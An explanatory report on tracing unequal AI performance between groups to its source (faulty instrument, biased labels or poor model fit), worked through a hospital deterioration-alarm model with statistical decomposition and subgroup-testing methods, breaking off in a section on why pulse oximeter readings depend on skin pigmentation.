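# Locating the source of an AI disparity: sensor, labels or model

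## The three places where a disparity can enter

An AI system shows a disparity when it performs better for one group of people than for another. A face recogniser may fail more often on women, or a diagnostic model may miss more disease in older patients. Measuring the gap takes little more than a set of test cases and a record of each person's group. Finding its source is harder, because a fault at any of three steps can cause it. A sensor turns a physical state into data, clinicians or clerks record the answers the system will learn from, and training fits a model to both.

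Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn nurses when a patient on an ordinary ward is about to deteriorate. An auditor reviews 100 past cases of deterioration in each of two groups and finds that the model raised the alarm for 60 patients in the larger group but only 45 in the smaller. Three teams at the hospital offer different explanations. The device engineers blame the pulse oximeter, the fingertip clip that estimates blood oxygen. They think it reads too high in the smaller group, making those patients look healthier than they are. The records staff blame the labels. The model was trained on past patients, who were labelled as "deteriorated" if they went to intensive care or died. Doctors may have been less ready to send patients from the smaller group to intensive care, so the model learned to treat their danger signs as harmless. The data scientists blame training, because the sample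 included few patients from the smaller group and the model fitted the majority. These results alone can't show which team is right, but each team would have the hospital do something different. The engineers would buy new oximeters, the records staff would redefine the outcome, and the data scientists would gather data from more patients and retrain the model.

The hospital is invented, but its components are common. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a real model of this type. The model uses 97 inputs, including vital signs and laboratory values, to predict death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Its developers fitted it to 901,491 admissions at seven hospitals.

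### From patient to score

$Z$ is the patient's true state, here the actual oxygen saturation of the blood, and $X$ is the instrument's reading of it. In a model with 97 inputs, $X$ is the whole list. $Y$ is what the hospital wants to know, which is whether this patient will become dangerously ill in the next day. No database holds $Y$, so the model is trained on the recorded label $L$, here the transfer or the death. $A$ is the patient's group. Training chooses a function $f$ so that the risk score $f(X)$ agrees as closely as possible with $L$ over past patients.

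$$Z \to X \to f(X) \qquad\qquad Z \to Y \to L$$

The two chains meet in training, which uses pairs of $X$ and $L$ but not $Z$ or $Y$. Group membership $A$ can alter any of the arrows. The drawing omits an arrow from $X$ to $L$. Doctors look at $X$ before they decide on a transfer, so the reading can also influence the label.

Social scientists call a quantity like $Y$ a construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the term into the debate about fair algorithms. They used it for things such as socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness, which researchers cannot observe and must infer from something they can. A proxy label is the recorded quantity that stands in for the construct. An arrest can stand in for a crime, the cost of care for the need for care, and a transfer for a deterioration. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the fairness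 literature come from a mismatch between a construct and its proxy.

### What an error looks like at each place

Jacobs and Wallach model an instrument's measurement as the truth plus an error, $X = Z + e$. The offset is the average of $e$, and the noise is its standard deviation. If the true blood oxygen level is 90% and the oximeter shows 93% every time, it has an offset of +3 points and no noise. If it shows 87%, 90% and 93%, it has no offset and a noise of 3 points. A disparity enters at the instrument when the distribution of $e$ depends on $A$. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of height on dating websites, which both men and women overstate, but men do so more often and by more.

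Labels can introduce a disparity when $P(L=1 \mid Y=1, A)$, the chance that a true case is recorded as one, differs by group. If doctors transfer 90 of every 100 deteriorating patients in one group and 70 in the other, the hospital has label bias, meaning that the relation between proxy and construct differs by group. The chance that a patient who was never in danger gets a positive label can also differ. Someone chooses the proxy, and then someone records it, sometimes inexactly. For example, the eCARTv5 developers used the time of the last recorded vital sign as the time of death. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats human labelling as measurement, in which each label reflects both the property of interest and the circumstances and habits of the person who assigned it.

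The model's learning error for group $a$ at reading $x$ is the difference between $f(x)$ and $P(L=1 \mid X=x, A=a)$, the frequency of positive labels among patients in the group with that reading. If 20 in 100 of these patients have a positive label and the model gives them a risk of 10%, the learning error is 10 percentage points. Because this measure uses only the recorded labels, a model can have no learning error and still be badly wrong about $Y$. Jones and Glocker (2025) make the same distinction in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. What they call dataset bias would remain even in a model that made no error on its own training data, while algorithmic bias comes from the model's imperfections.

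Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of true cases that a system detects. The hospital's model has a recall of 45% in the smaller group, and the other 55 patients are its false negatives. Real systems have similar recall. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores across seven hospital campuses, and the best of them, eCARTv5, had a sensitivity of 52.2% at its moderate-risk threshold. Recall also depends on how true cases are counted. Evaluators usually count them by the label $L$, because that is the data they have. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate but the records show only 80 of them, and the model flags 48 of those 80 and 4 of the unrecorded 20. Recall is then 60% against the label and 52% against the construct.

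Score calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a score of 10%, about 10 should deteriorate. If 20 of every 100 such patients in one group deteriorate, the score understates that group's risk. In device calibration, by contrast, the maker fits an instrument's output to reference measurements.

A group can lose out merely because its readings scatter more, even without a systematic offset. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, wrote that purely random error leaves a model's parameters, given enough data, where correct measurements would have put them. This is true of random error added to a continuous label, but not in general. Random error in an input flattens the relation between input and outcome. When the noise has the same spread as the true values, a straight-line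 fit recovers half the true slope. With a yes-or-no label, flipping 5% of the records at random turns a true risk of 10% into a recorded risk of 14% (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05). *From Ground Truth to Measurement* cites a similar 2023 result by Gruber and colleagues.

Errors at different places also interact. If an oximeter reads 3 points high in one group only, a reading of 92 means 92 for some patients and 89 for others, and no single value of $f(92)$ suits both. If the model can tell the groups apart, from $A$ itself or from other inputs, it can learn to correct for the difference. If it cannot, its output is an average that leans towards the larger group. The model then fits poorly because of the oximeter, and the sensible convention is to attribute the disparity to the earliest step at which a number is wrong.

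When one group's labels are wrong, a model's ability to tell the groups apart harms that group instead. For eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and a patient attribute, Jones and Glocker relabelled a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained classifiers on the result, and tested them on clean labels. They also measured how well a classifier could recognise the group from the image, using AUC (the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing). The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in one set of retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. Below 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy, because the mislabelled group benefited from the correct pattern in everyone else's labels. As the group became easier to recognise, it lost more accuracy. The same labelling error can therefore produce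 a clear gap in one application and hardly any in another.

### Where the training sample belongs

The make-up of the training sample belongs with the model rather than in a fourth category, even though it is a fact about the data and is often what people mean by "biased data". A group can be scarce in a sample while all its readings and labels are correct. The harm arises when training has to fit $f$ for that group from only a few examples.

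Suresh and Guttag formalize the separation. In their pipeline, one function selects people from the population, two more turn the ideal features and labels into the measured ones (the arrows from $Z$ to $X$ and from $Y$ to $L$ above), and learning comes after. They point out that even faithful sampling may not be enough: a group that makes up 5% of the population makes up 5% of a perfect sample, and the model will probably still be less reliable for it. They also note that the usual remedy, collecting more people, helps only if the measurements are acceptable to begin with. In their illustration, an engineer finds that her smile detector misses more women, adds pictures of women, and sees it improve. A colleague whose model rates job candidates also adds more women to his data but sees no improvement, because his labels are human ratings and the new ones come from the same source as the old.

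A group's scarcity in the training data is a reason to suspect that training caused a disparity, but it isn't enough to establish it. The admissions used to train eCARTv5 included 1,445 of American Indian or Alaska Native patients and 666 of Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients, the smallest racial group in the data. When Churpek and colleagues tested the model elsewhere, it ranked patients by risk least well in the first group (an AUC of 0.814) and best of all racial groups in the second (0.862).

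A lack of diversity in samples can also cause a disparity through the instrument, because manufacturers calibrate devices on samples of people. *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems* (da Silva, Birminghamm and colleagues, 2026) attributes the pulse oximeter's overestimates in people with darker skin to calibration on insufficiently diverse populations. An AI developer who enrols more patients will then collect more readings with the same error.

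### How published taxonomies draw the lines

Most taxonomies follow the life of a system from data collection to use, but they group the causes differently. Suresh and Guttag list six types of bias: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, evaluation and deployment. Their measurement bias covers both features and labels, so a problem for the device engineers and a problem for the hospital's records staff would fall under the same heading. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, also groups feature and label problems together.

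The engineer Achuta Kadambi divided the sources of bias differently in a 2021 article in *Science*, which Scientific American's *Fixing Medical Devices That Are Biased against Race or Gender* summarises. Physical bias lies in the mechanics of a device, computational bias lies in its software or the data sets behind it, and interpretation bias arises when clinicians apply unequal, race-based standards to a readout. This scheme separates the instrument from the other sources but groups labels with training. *Going beyond the means* (Charpignon, Carrel and colleagues, 2023) uses Kadambi's scheme to review medical devices but leaves out AI.

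The closest match to the three places comes from medical imaging. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes acquisition shift (a different scanner or protocol), annotation shift (a different labelling policy) and changes in who is in the sample. The paper covers differences between data sets, but its distinctions also apply to groups within a single data set.

| Account | Instrument | Labels | Training |
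|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and Guttag | measurement bias | measurement bias | representation and aggregation bias |
| Kadambi, in Scientific American | physical bias | computational bias | computational bias |
| *Causality matters in medical imaging* | acquisition shift | annotation shift | population and prevalence shift (sample only) |
| Jones and Glocker | presentation disparity (nearest fit) | annotation disparity | algorithmic bias |
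| Darapaneni and colleagues | measurement bias | measurement and labelling bias | representation, aggregation and learning bias |

The last row comes from the textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, in which Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) give each source of bias its own remedy and insist that the remedies "are not interchangeable". They prescribe stratified data collection for representation bias, a training objective that gives groups more equal weight for learning bias, and more diverse annotators for labelling bias. For measurement bias, they prescribe having domain experts validate the proxy across groups. That is good advice for a label such as cost, but it does little for an oximeter, where the obvious check is a more trustworthy measurement of the same blood. Because the category includes both instruments and labels, a single remedy can suit only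 one of them.

### Why "bias" misleads

Nearly all of these authors use the word "bias", and they mean at least three things by it. Jacobs and Wallach use "statistically biased" to describe a ruler with an offset. *A survey of recent methods for addressing AI fairness and bias* uses a similar definition from health research: systematic error due to flaws in a study's design, conduct or analysis. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* instead defines bias as a systematic partiality that puts some groups at a disadvantage. Its examples include the belief that Black people tolerate more pain, which is a prejudice, and an oximetry algorithm that is less accurate on darker skin, which can happen without anyone holding such a belief.

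Statistical bias, unequal accuracy and prejudice can each occur without the others. An oximeter that reads 3 points high for everybody has a statistical bias but is equally inaccurate for all groups. One with no offset but twice the noise in one group is statistically unbiased, yet it serves that group worse. A nurse who discounts a correct reading because of the patient's race is acting on prejudice, even though the instrument, labels and model are all in order. Instrument errors are also not reliably larger for socially disadvantaged groups. Charpignon and colleagues describe an Australian comparison in which non-contact infrared and temporal artery thermometers differed by 0.27°C in patients with light skin and by 0.12°C in those with medium dark skin.

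## What the recorded data alone can reveal

The hospital's auditor already has every patient's inputs, risk score, recorded label and group. Checking the oximeter would mean drawing arterial blood, and checking the labels would mean asking doctors to reread charts. Analysing the existing records takes much less work, so it makes sense to find out first how much the auditor can learn from them about the source of the disparity.

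### Splitting a gap by case mix

A model may make more errors in one group just because that group has more of the hard cases. Suppose 20% of the cases in group $a$ are severe, and the model gets 10% of the mild cases and 30% of the severe ones wrong. Its overall error rate in group $a$ is then 14%. In group $b$, half of the cases are severe, and the model gets 10% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe ones wrong. Its overall error rate there is 25%, which is 11 percentage points higher.

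To see how much of this is case mix, imagine group $a$ with its own error rates but with half of its cases severe, as in group $b$. The model would then be wrong in 20% of cases. Case mix therefore accounts for the 6 points between 14% and 20%. The other 5 points arise because the model does worse on group $b$'s severe cases than on group $a$'s. In general, if $p_{ak}$ is the share of group $a$'s cases that are of type $k$, and $e_{ak}$ is the error rate on them, the gap between the overall error rates $E_a$ and $E_b$ is

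$$E_b - E_a = \sum_k (p_{bk}-p_{ak})\,e_{ak} \;+\; \sum_k p_{bk}\,(e_{bk}-e_{ak}).$$

The left-hand sum is the case-mix part and the right-hand sum is the like-for-like part.

The idea goes back to the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa, who in 1955 published a method for dividing the difference between two rates into components, such as the difference between the death rates of two populations with different age structures. Economists use a regression version, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, introduced in two 1973 papers on wages. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the two methods coincide when the outcome is yes-or-no, every explanatory variable is categorical, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. They also note that Kitagawa's method needs only the share of each population in each category and the rate within that category. A hospital could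 therefore let outsiders use the method without releasing individual patient records.

The split depends on which factor the auditor changes first. If the auditor starts by giving group $a$ the error rates of group $b$ while leaving its case mix alone, group $a$'s overall error rate rises from 14% to 16%, so the like-for-like part is now 2 points and case mix gets 9. The 3 points that moved belong to both causes jointly: group $b$ has 30 percentage points more severe cases, and the model's error rate on severe cases is 10 points higher in that group. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) gives a formula with a separate term for this joint effect, which here would assign 6 points to case mix, 2 to the like-for-like part and 3 to the joint effect. Kitagawa's two-part version weights by the average of the two groups and assigns 7.5 points to case mix and 3.5 to the like-for-like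 part. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, see no general reason to prefer one order over another. An auditor can report both orders. In this example, the auditor can safely conclude that case mix accounts for more than half the gap, because it does so in either order.

The calculation also relies on the severity column being accurate. If severity depends on an oximeter that reads high in group $b$, some of that group's severe patients are recorded as mild, so the calculation compares patients whose true severity differs.

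With 97 inputs, hardly any two patients match exactly, so counting errors by type of case no longer works. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) instead train a second classifier to guess which population a case came from. Cases it cannot place with confidence are of kinds found in both populations, and we can compare the model's performance on similar inputs only among these shared cases. In their running example, a model that predicts whether people have jobs was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. The method divides such a drop into three parts. The first is how much harder the shared cases are than West Virginia's cases as a whole. The second comes from differences between the states in how inputs relate to the outcome among the shared cases, and the third comes from kinds of people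 who are frequent in Maryland but rare in West Virginia.

The same calculation works for two groups of patients in one hospital, but the part of the disparity it attributes to a different relation between inputs and outcome is hard to interpret. Cai and colleagues list changes in measurement error, changes in people's behaviour and unrecorded factors among the possible causes of such a difference. If this part is large, both the device and the records remain plausible sources of the disparity.

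### Unequal results from the best possible model

A gap between groups can appear even when the instrument, the labels and the training are all sound. Suppose that in both groups, 30% of patients with a low oxygen reading deteriorate, as do 5% of those with a normal reading. The model raises an alarm for every low reading, so an alarm indicates a 30% risk in either group. Among 1,000 patients in group $a$, 100 have low readings, and 30 of them deteriorate, along with 45 of the other 900. The model catches 30 of 75 cases, a recall of 40%. In group $b$, 400 of 1,000 patients have low readings, and the model catches 120 of 150 cases, a recall of 80%. Among patients who stay well, 33% in group $b$ get a false alarm, compared with 8% in group $a$.

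Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call this effect infra-marginality in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They argue that when the distribution of risk differs between groups, we should expect error rates to differ too, even if the model gets each person's risk right. Forcing the rates to match would often mean treating some low-risk people as high-risk, or the reverse.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out when this happens. They study the best predictor that the inputs allow, which returns the true frequency of the recorded outcome, $P(L=1 \mid X)$, for each set of inputs. They then draw causal graphs of how two groups can differ. In some graphs the inputs influence the outcome, as education influences income. In others the outcome influences the inputs, as a disease produces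 a shadow on an X-ray. Each direction has two simple patterns.

| Pattern | What differs between groups | What is the same | What accounts for the gap if the best model does not see the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the inputs | risk at given inputs | the inputs |
| Outcome shift | risk at given inputs | the inputs | neither inputs nor outcome |
| Label shift | frequency of the outcome | inputs at a given outcome | the outcome |
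| Presentation shift | inputs at a given outcome | frequency of the outcome | neither inputs nor outcome |

"Label shift" means only that the condition is more common in one group, not that any labels are wrong. The oxygen example above is a covariate shift.

Under any of these patterns, the best predictor may perform better in some groups than in others. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) makes a related point about medical images. A disease may be harder to see in one group, so a difference in performance alone is weak evidence that the algorithm is biased.

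The hospital's competing explanations do not correspond to the rows of this table. An oximeter that reads high in one group changes the risk at a given reading, and doctors who transfer fewer of that group's patients to intensive care change the recorded risk at a given reading. Either fault violates the equality that defines covariate shift, and so does a real difference in health.

Equal performance on the recorded data does not prove that there is no disparity. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) criticises the common practice of splitting one dataset at random into training and test cases, because the test cases then have the same faults as the training cases. Suppose 100 patients in group $b$ deteriorate but the records omit the 50 with unusual symptoms. A model trained on these records learns to recognise the usual symptoms and flags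 30 of the 50 recorded cases and none of the others. Its recall is 60% on the recorded cases but 30% on all 100. If recall in group $a$ is also 60%, an auditor using these records finds no disparity.

### Comparing like with like by reweighting

Pfohl and colleagues recommend supplementing the ordinary comparison of groups with a second calculation, which tests whether a chosen quantity, the control variable, can account for the gap. In the oxygen example, the auditor would pool all patients and weight them so that 10% of the pool has low readings, as in group $a$. The model's recall in the weighted pool is 40%, the same as in group $a$, so the readings account for that group's low recall. Weighting the pool to 40% low readings would likewise reproduce group $b$'s recall of 80%.

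When there are many inputs, the weights come from a classifier that estimates the probability that someone with a given patient's inputs belongs to the group in question. Each patient's weight is proportional to this probability. Because the probability cannot exceed 1, a few unusual patients cannot dominate the result, as they can in schemes that divide by such a probability.

The calculation doubles as a statistical test. For a model that does not see the group, a difference that remains after weighting on the inputs is evidence against

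$$L \perp A \mid X,$$

which states that group membership carries no further information about the recorded outcome once the inputs are known. Weighting on the model's own score instead tests whether score calibration differs between groups.

To check the theory, Pfohl and colleagues generated artificial data for each pattern, trained tree-based models on 50,000 cases and tested them on 20,000 more. The results largely matched the predictions. Weighting on the inputs removed the gap in average prediction loss only under covariate shift, or when the inputs revealed the group. Weighting on the outcome removed it only under label shift, and then only if group was not an input to the model. Adding each person's group to the inputs improved predictions in every pattern except covariate shift, provided the other inputs did not already reveal it. The improvement was in the loss, while recall and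 false alarms often rose or fell together.

They then used Californian census records from 2013 to 2018, for which nobody knows the true causal graph. One task was to predict whether a working adult earned more than \$50,000 a year. In the data, 50% of white people and 20% of Hispanic people did. The inputs accounted for much of the performance gap between racial and ethnic groups, and adding group membership helped only slightly. The other task was to predict which people on low incomes had public health insurance. Here the inputs generally did not account for the gaps, and adding group membership improved predictions for nearly every group. The groups therefore differ in some way related to insurance that the recorded inputs don't capture. There might be an unrecorded difference in their circumstances, or one group might report its insurance less accurately. The test can't distinguish between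 these explanations.

Passing the test also doesn't show that the model fits every group well. Under covariate shift, a model that ignored the readings and raised alarms by coin toss would pass the test on the inputs, because it treats people with the same inputs in the same way. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their procedure can therefore miss a gap caused by poor fit, including poor fit because a group is scarce in the training data. An auditor has to check fit separately, for instance by seeing whether a retrained model does better. In the income task, using a separate model for each group fixed a calibration problem in the smallest group (8,910 of about 950,000 people), but adding group membership to the inputs of a shared model did not.

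Weighting on the inputs fails in a different way when the inputs reveal the group. If a classifier can tell almost without error from a chest X-ray whether the patient is a man or a woman, few men and women have X-rays similar enough to compare, and the weighting will appear to account for any gap, whatever its cause. Jones and Glocker found that mislabelling one group did the most damage in datasets whose inputs reveal the group, so the test is weakest where wrong labels are most harmful.

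The sample may also misrepresent the people it came from. In one of the simulations, sampling kept 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of those with it in one group and 25% in the other. A person with a true risk of 20% would then seem to have a risk of about 13.5% in the first group and 7.2% in the second. A model can match both figures perfectly and still underestimate everyone's risk. The sample alone would not reveal the error, because it has no record of the people left out.

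### From groups to variables

A hospital that knows inputs account for a gap still doesn't know which inputs to look at. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that can trace a gap to single variables. It compares a source population, where the model works well, with a target population, where it does not. The method switches three things from source to target in turn: the demographic make-up, the distribution of the other inputs given the demographics, and the distribution of the outcome given all inputs. It records how much performance changes at each step. The three changes in performance add up to the total gap, as in the worked example with mild and severe cases.

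The method then divides the later steps among individual variables. Performance may drop sharply for some kinds of patients and hardly at all for others. For each variable, Feng and colleagues estimate how much of this variation in the drop would appear if only that variable had shifted, much like $R^2$ in regression. Because this share depends on which other variables shift too, they average over the possible combinations using Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors.

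One test of the method used a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The model's accuracy was 70% for general patients at a large safety-net hospital (one that treats many poor and uninsured people) but 53% for patients with heart failure. Most of the drop came from differences in the inputs. Nearly every variable differed between the two populations, so comparing averages was useless, but the method singled out two diagnoses: drug-induced conditions, and mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible, since over 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

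The other test concerned public health insurance. A model trained on people in Nebraska was right for 84% of them, but for only 66% of people in Louisiana. This time the drop in accuracy came mainly from a difference in how the inputs related to the outcome, and income contributed most to that difference. Feng and colleagues suggest that the same income may mean something different where living costs differ. Different eligibility rules could presumably produce the same pattern.

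The method does not require a full causal graph, so it is far easier to use than most earlier methods. It does require overlap, meaning that every kind of person in one population must have counterparts in the other, and enough labelled cases to estimate its statistical models. It also relies on an assumption about what a shift in one variable alone would look like, for example that the chosen diagnoses come before the others in the causal order. When a variable matters for the relation between inputs and outcome, Feng and colleagues list several possible reasons: a real difference in that relation, a difference in measurement error, a different definition of the outcome, or the absence of another useful variable. Analysing individual variables therefore narrows the search for a cause but does not show whether the disparity comes from the instrument, the labels or a real difference between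 the populations.

Some variable-level methods give wrong answers even with unlimited data. Quintero and colleagues examined two popular ways of splitting a prediction formula into one contribution per variable, functional ANOVA and accumulated local effects. Suppose the formula is $x_1 + x_2$ in both populations, but $x_1$ averages 0 in the first and 5 in the second. Functional ANOVA measures each contribution from the local average, so in the second population it splits $x_1$ into a constant 5 and a contribution of $x_1 - 5$. Comparing the two breakdowns then suggests that the effect of $x_1$ on the outcome has fallen by 5 and the constant has risen by 5. These errors cancel in the total, but anyone reading the breakdown variable by variable would look for a change in the formula that never happened. Quintero and colleagues show that breakdowns avoid this problem if they do not depend on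 the population's own distribution of inputs.

### Testing for affected subgroups

A 2-point fall in a model's overall accuracy can also conceal a 15-point fall for a small number of patients. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, designed a pair of tests for this situation, called SHIFT. The analyst decides in advance the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop in performance that matter. One test checks whether performance has dropped by more than that amount in any subgroup above that size because of a shift in the inputs. The other does the same for shifts in the relation between inputs and outcome. To guard against chance findings, the analyst uses one part of the data to find a suspicious subgroup and another part to test it.

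If either test raises a flag, SHIFT looks for a small set of variables that could be responsible. It reverses the usual logic by starting from the hypothesis that a shift in, say, income alone explains the drop, and it flags income unless the data refute this. With enough data, SHIFT will fail to flag the true explanation at most 5% of the time, provided that explanation is among the candidates. With too little data, it will also flag variables that aren't responsible, because there isn't enough evidence to rule them out.

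In simulations with 8,000 cases per population, SHIFT detected a subgroup with a changed relation between inputs and outcome in 56% of trials, compared with 26% and 6% for two standard tests. It detected a shift in the inputs in 94% of trials, compared with 46% for the better of the two tests. A subgroup may therefore still have a changed relation even when SHIFT finds nothing.

Singh and colleagues also used data from Nebraska and Louisiana, with a new model and larger samples. Accuracy fell by 13.7% on average, and by 19.4% in a subgroup that made up half of the Louisiana data. They sorted the 34 inputs into five categories, and the tests flagged the demographic category. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup, and only with the flagged variables, raised its overall AUC in Louisiana from 69.2 to 74.8 on a scale of 100. Retraining it for everyone raised the AUC to only 73.0 and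 made predictions worse for some people. This is a good argument for targeted repair, although a successful update shows only that the model now fits Louisiana's records better.

In Singh and colleagues' most instructive example for an auditor, a model for predicting unplanned readmissions moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, and its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average. In a subgroup covering 42% of the new patients, it fell by 15.4%. SHIFT flagged the same variable for both kinds of shift, the number of emergency department visits. Singh and colleagues suspected that the variable might not mean the same thing at both hospitals, so they checked how each hospital extracted it from its databases. The procedures differed, and after they corrected the extraction, the test for a shift in the inputs no longer found a significant drop.

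This was an instrument error in this report's terms, with a database query as the instrument. The researchers used the statistics to decide where to look, but they found the cause by reading the extraction procedures. Real differences in how often patients visit the emergency department and in what those visits mean for their health could together have raised the same two flags.

*Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) presents a method for searching for subgroups, described by simple rules, in which two populations have similar inputs but differ most in their outcomes. The method can also search for subgroups in which the outcomes are similar. In a heart disease dataset, men had a much higher rate of disease than women overall, but the rates were similar among younger people with high cholesterol and a high maximum heart rate. Xu and Vreeken also prove that a subgroup can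 sometimes rule out a causal explanation. If group membership affected the outcome only through the recorded inputs, the two populations could not differ within a subgroup where those inputs made no difference to the outcome. Finding such a subgroup is evidence that group membership affects the outcome in some other way, but the cause could be patients' biology or the habits of whoever recorded the outcome.

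### Three stories behind one set of records

A small example shows why none of these methods can pinpoint the source of a disparity. Among patients with a normal oximeter reading, the records list 5% of group $a$ and 10% of group $b$ as deteriorating. Suppose that in group $a$ the readings and labels are correct, and that the risk of deterioration is 5% at truly normal oxygen and 30% at truly low oxygen. At least three explanations for group $b$'s higher rate fit these figures.

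In one case, the oximeter is at fault. A fifth of group $b$'s normal readings come from patients whose oxygen is actually low, and those patients deteriorate at the higher rate. In another, the oximeter is right and the true risk is 5%, but the hospital wrongly records 5.3% of the patients who stayed well as having deteriorated, perhaps because it moves some of them to intensive care as a precaution. In the last, the readings and labels are both correct, and group $b$'s patients face twice the risk at normal oxygen, for example because more of them have a lung disease that no input captures.

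| Account of group $b$ | How the recorded 10% comes about | Low oxygen in 100 blood samples | Real events among 10 recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oximeter hides low oxygen | 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 30% | 20 | 10 |
| Records overstate events | 5% + 0.053 × 95% | 0 | 5 |
| Risk is really higher | 10% | 0 | 10 |

A larger sample would not help distinguish the three accounts, because all of them predict 10%. With a million patients, the auditor could be sure that the figure is 10% rather than 9% or 11%, but not which account is correct. Mixtures of the accounts also fit. For example, if 10% of the normal readings hide low oxygen, the true risk is 7.5%, and false records for 2.7% of the patients who stayed well bring the total to 10%. The records supply a single number, but the accounts contain several unknowns, so different combinations of values can produce the same result.

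Jones and Glocker state the general result that, for any dataset, one can construct opposing causal models that fit it equally well, with the same correction method right under one model and wrong under another. They conclude that every method for measuring or reducing bias rests on causal assumptions, stated or not. That seems right, and it applies to the tests above. An auditor who reads a failed test of $L \perp A \mid X$ as proof of biased labels has assumed that the oximeter works and that the groups are equally healthy at the same readings.

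The two right-hand columns of the table show what would separate the accounts. Arterial blood samples taken at the same time as normal readings would reveal a faulty oximeter. A small sample would be enough, because if a fifth of normal readings in group $b$ miss low oxygen, the chance of finding no case among 30 randomly chosen patients is about 0.1%. To test the labels, doctors who do not know the patient's group could review the charts and judge whether each recorded deterioration was real. They should also read some charts without a recorded event, since missed cases can offset false ones. If the blood samples and charts both agree with the records, a real difference in risk becomes the most likely account, though only by elimination. Measuring the suspected lung disease would support this account directly if patients with equally healthy lungs fared alike in both groups.

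All three accounts concern how often events are recorded, which would be the same if the hospital had never trained a model. The data scientists' explanation, that training served group $b$ badly, is instead about the model. If the two groups are equally numerous among patients with normal readings, a model that cannot distinguish them does best by assigning all these patients a risk of 7.5%. That is 2.5 points too high for group $a$ and 2.5 points too low for group $b$, and the auditor can see both errors by comparing scores with records. A model given each patient's group can output 5% for group $a$ and 10% for group $b$, which removes both errors.

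Poor fit to the recorded label is visible in the records if they include enough cases from the group. Finding out whether the cause is noise, variance or a model of the wrong form takes further experiments, but these can also use the recorded labels. Even a perfect fit, however, can't show whether the oximeter or the labels are accurate. The score of 10% is correct if group $b$'s risk is really higher. It is also correct if the oximeter misses low oxygen, although the nurse who answers the alarm will see a reassuring reading. If the records overstate events, the score is twice the true risk.

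Corbett-Davies and Goel make a similar distinction in criminal justice. When labels are accurate, fitting a separate model for each group can account for a predictor that means different things in different groups. But they see no easy solution when police arrest one group more readily for the same offence, because arrests and convictions are usually all that anyone observes. Some practitioners predict arrests for violent crime instead, believing these are less prone to such errors. That belief has to rest on something other than the arrest records, just as the hospital needs a blood sample to check its oximeter. Any formal test for label bias likewise needs a further measurement or an assumption in its place.

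## How a pulse oximeter's reading comes to depend on skin tone

The auditor could use blood samples to check whether the hospital's oximeters misread some patients, but not to find out why. An oximeter's calculation is meant to cancel the effect of anything that does not pulse, including skin, but the cancellation is incomplete, to a degree that varies between oximeter models.

### From two colours of light to a percentage

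A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light into a fingertip and measures how much of each comes out. Haemoglobin, the protein in blood that carries oxygen, absorbs less red light and more infrared when it is loaded with oxygen than when it is not. *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters Taking into Consideration Skin Pigmentation* (2024), a US Food and Drug Administration briefing for its outside advisers, gives the usual wavelengths as 660 and 940 nanometres.

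Skin, bone and veins absorb light too. To single out the arteries, the device uses the heartbeat. Each beat pushes a little extra arterial blood into the finger, and the light at the detector dips. The device divides the dip by the average brightness for each colour, then takes the ratio of the two results. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, write this as

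$$R = \frac{\Delta T_{\text{red}}/\bar T_{\text{red}}}{\Delta T_{\text{IR}}/\bar T_{\text{IR}}}, \qquad \text{SpO}_2 = C_1 - C_2 R,$$

where $\Delta T$ is the change in transmitted light over a pulse and $\bar T$ is the average over many pulses. Suppose the red light averages 1,000 units and dips by 8, while the infrared averages 2,000 and dips by 20. The dips are 0.8% and 1%, so $R$ is 0.8.

The maker calibrates the device by finding the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ experimentally. Volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while staff measure the saturation of their arterial blood (SaO2). The maker then fits a line from $R$ to SaO2, and the device uses the resulting constants for every patient. If $C_1 = 110$ and $C_2 = 25$, for example, an $R$ of 0.8 becomes an SpO2 of 90%.

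### How melanin gets into the ratio

Melanin, the pigment in the outer layer of the skin, does not pulse. If it blocks half the red light in the example, the average falls from 1,000 to 500 and the dip from 8 to 4, so the dip is still 0.8% of the average. The FDA nevertheless concludes that the ratio does not fully remove the effect of pigment.

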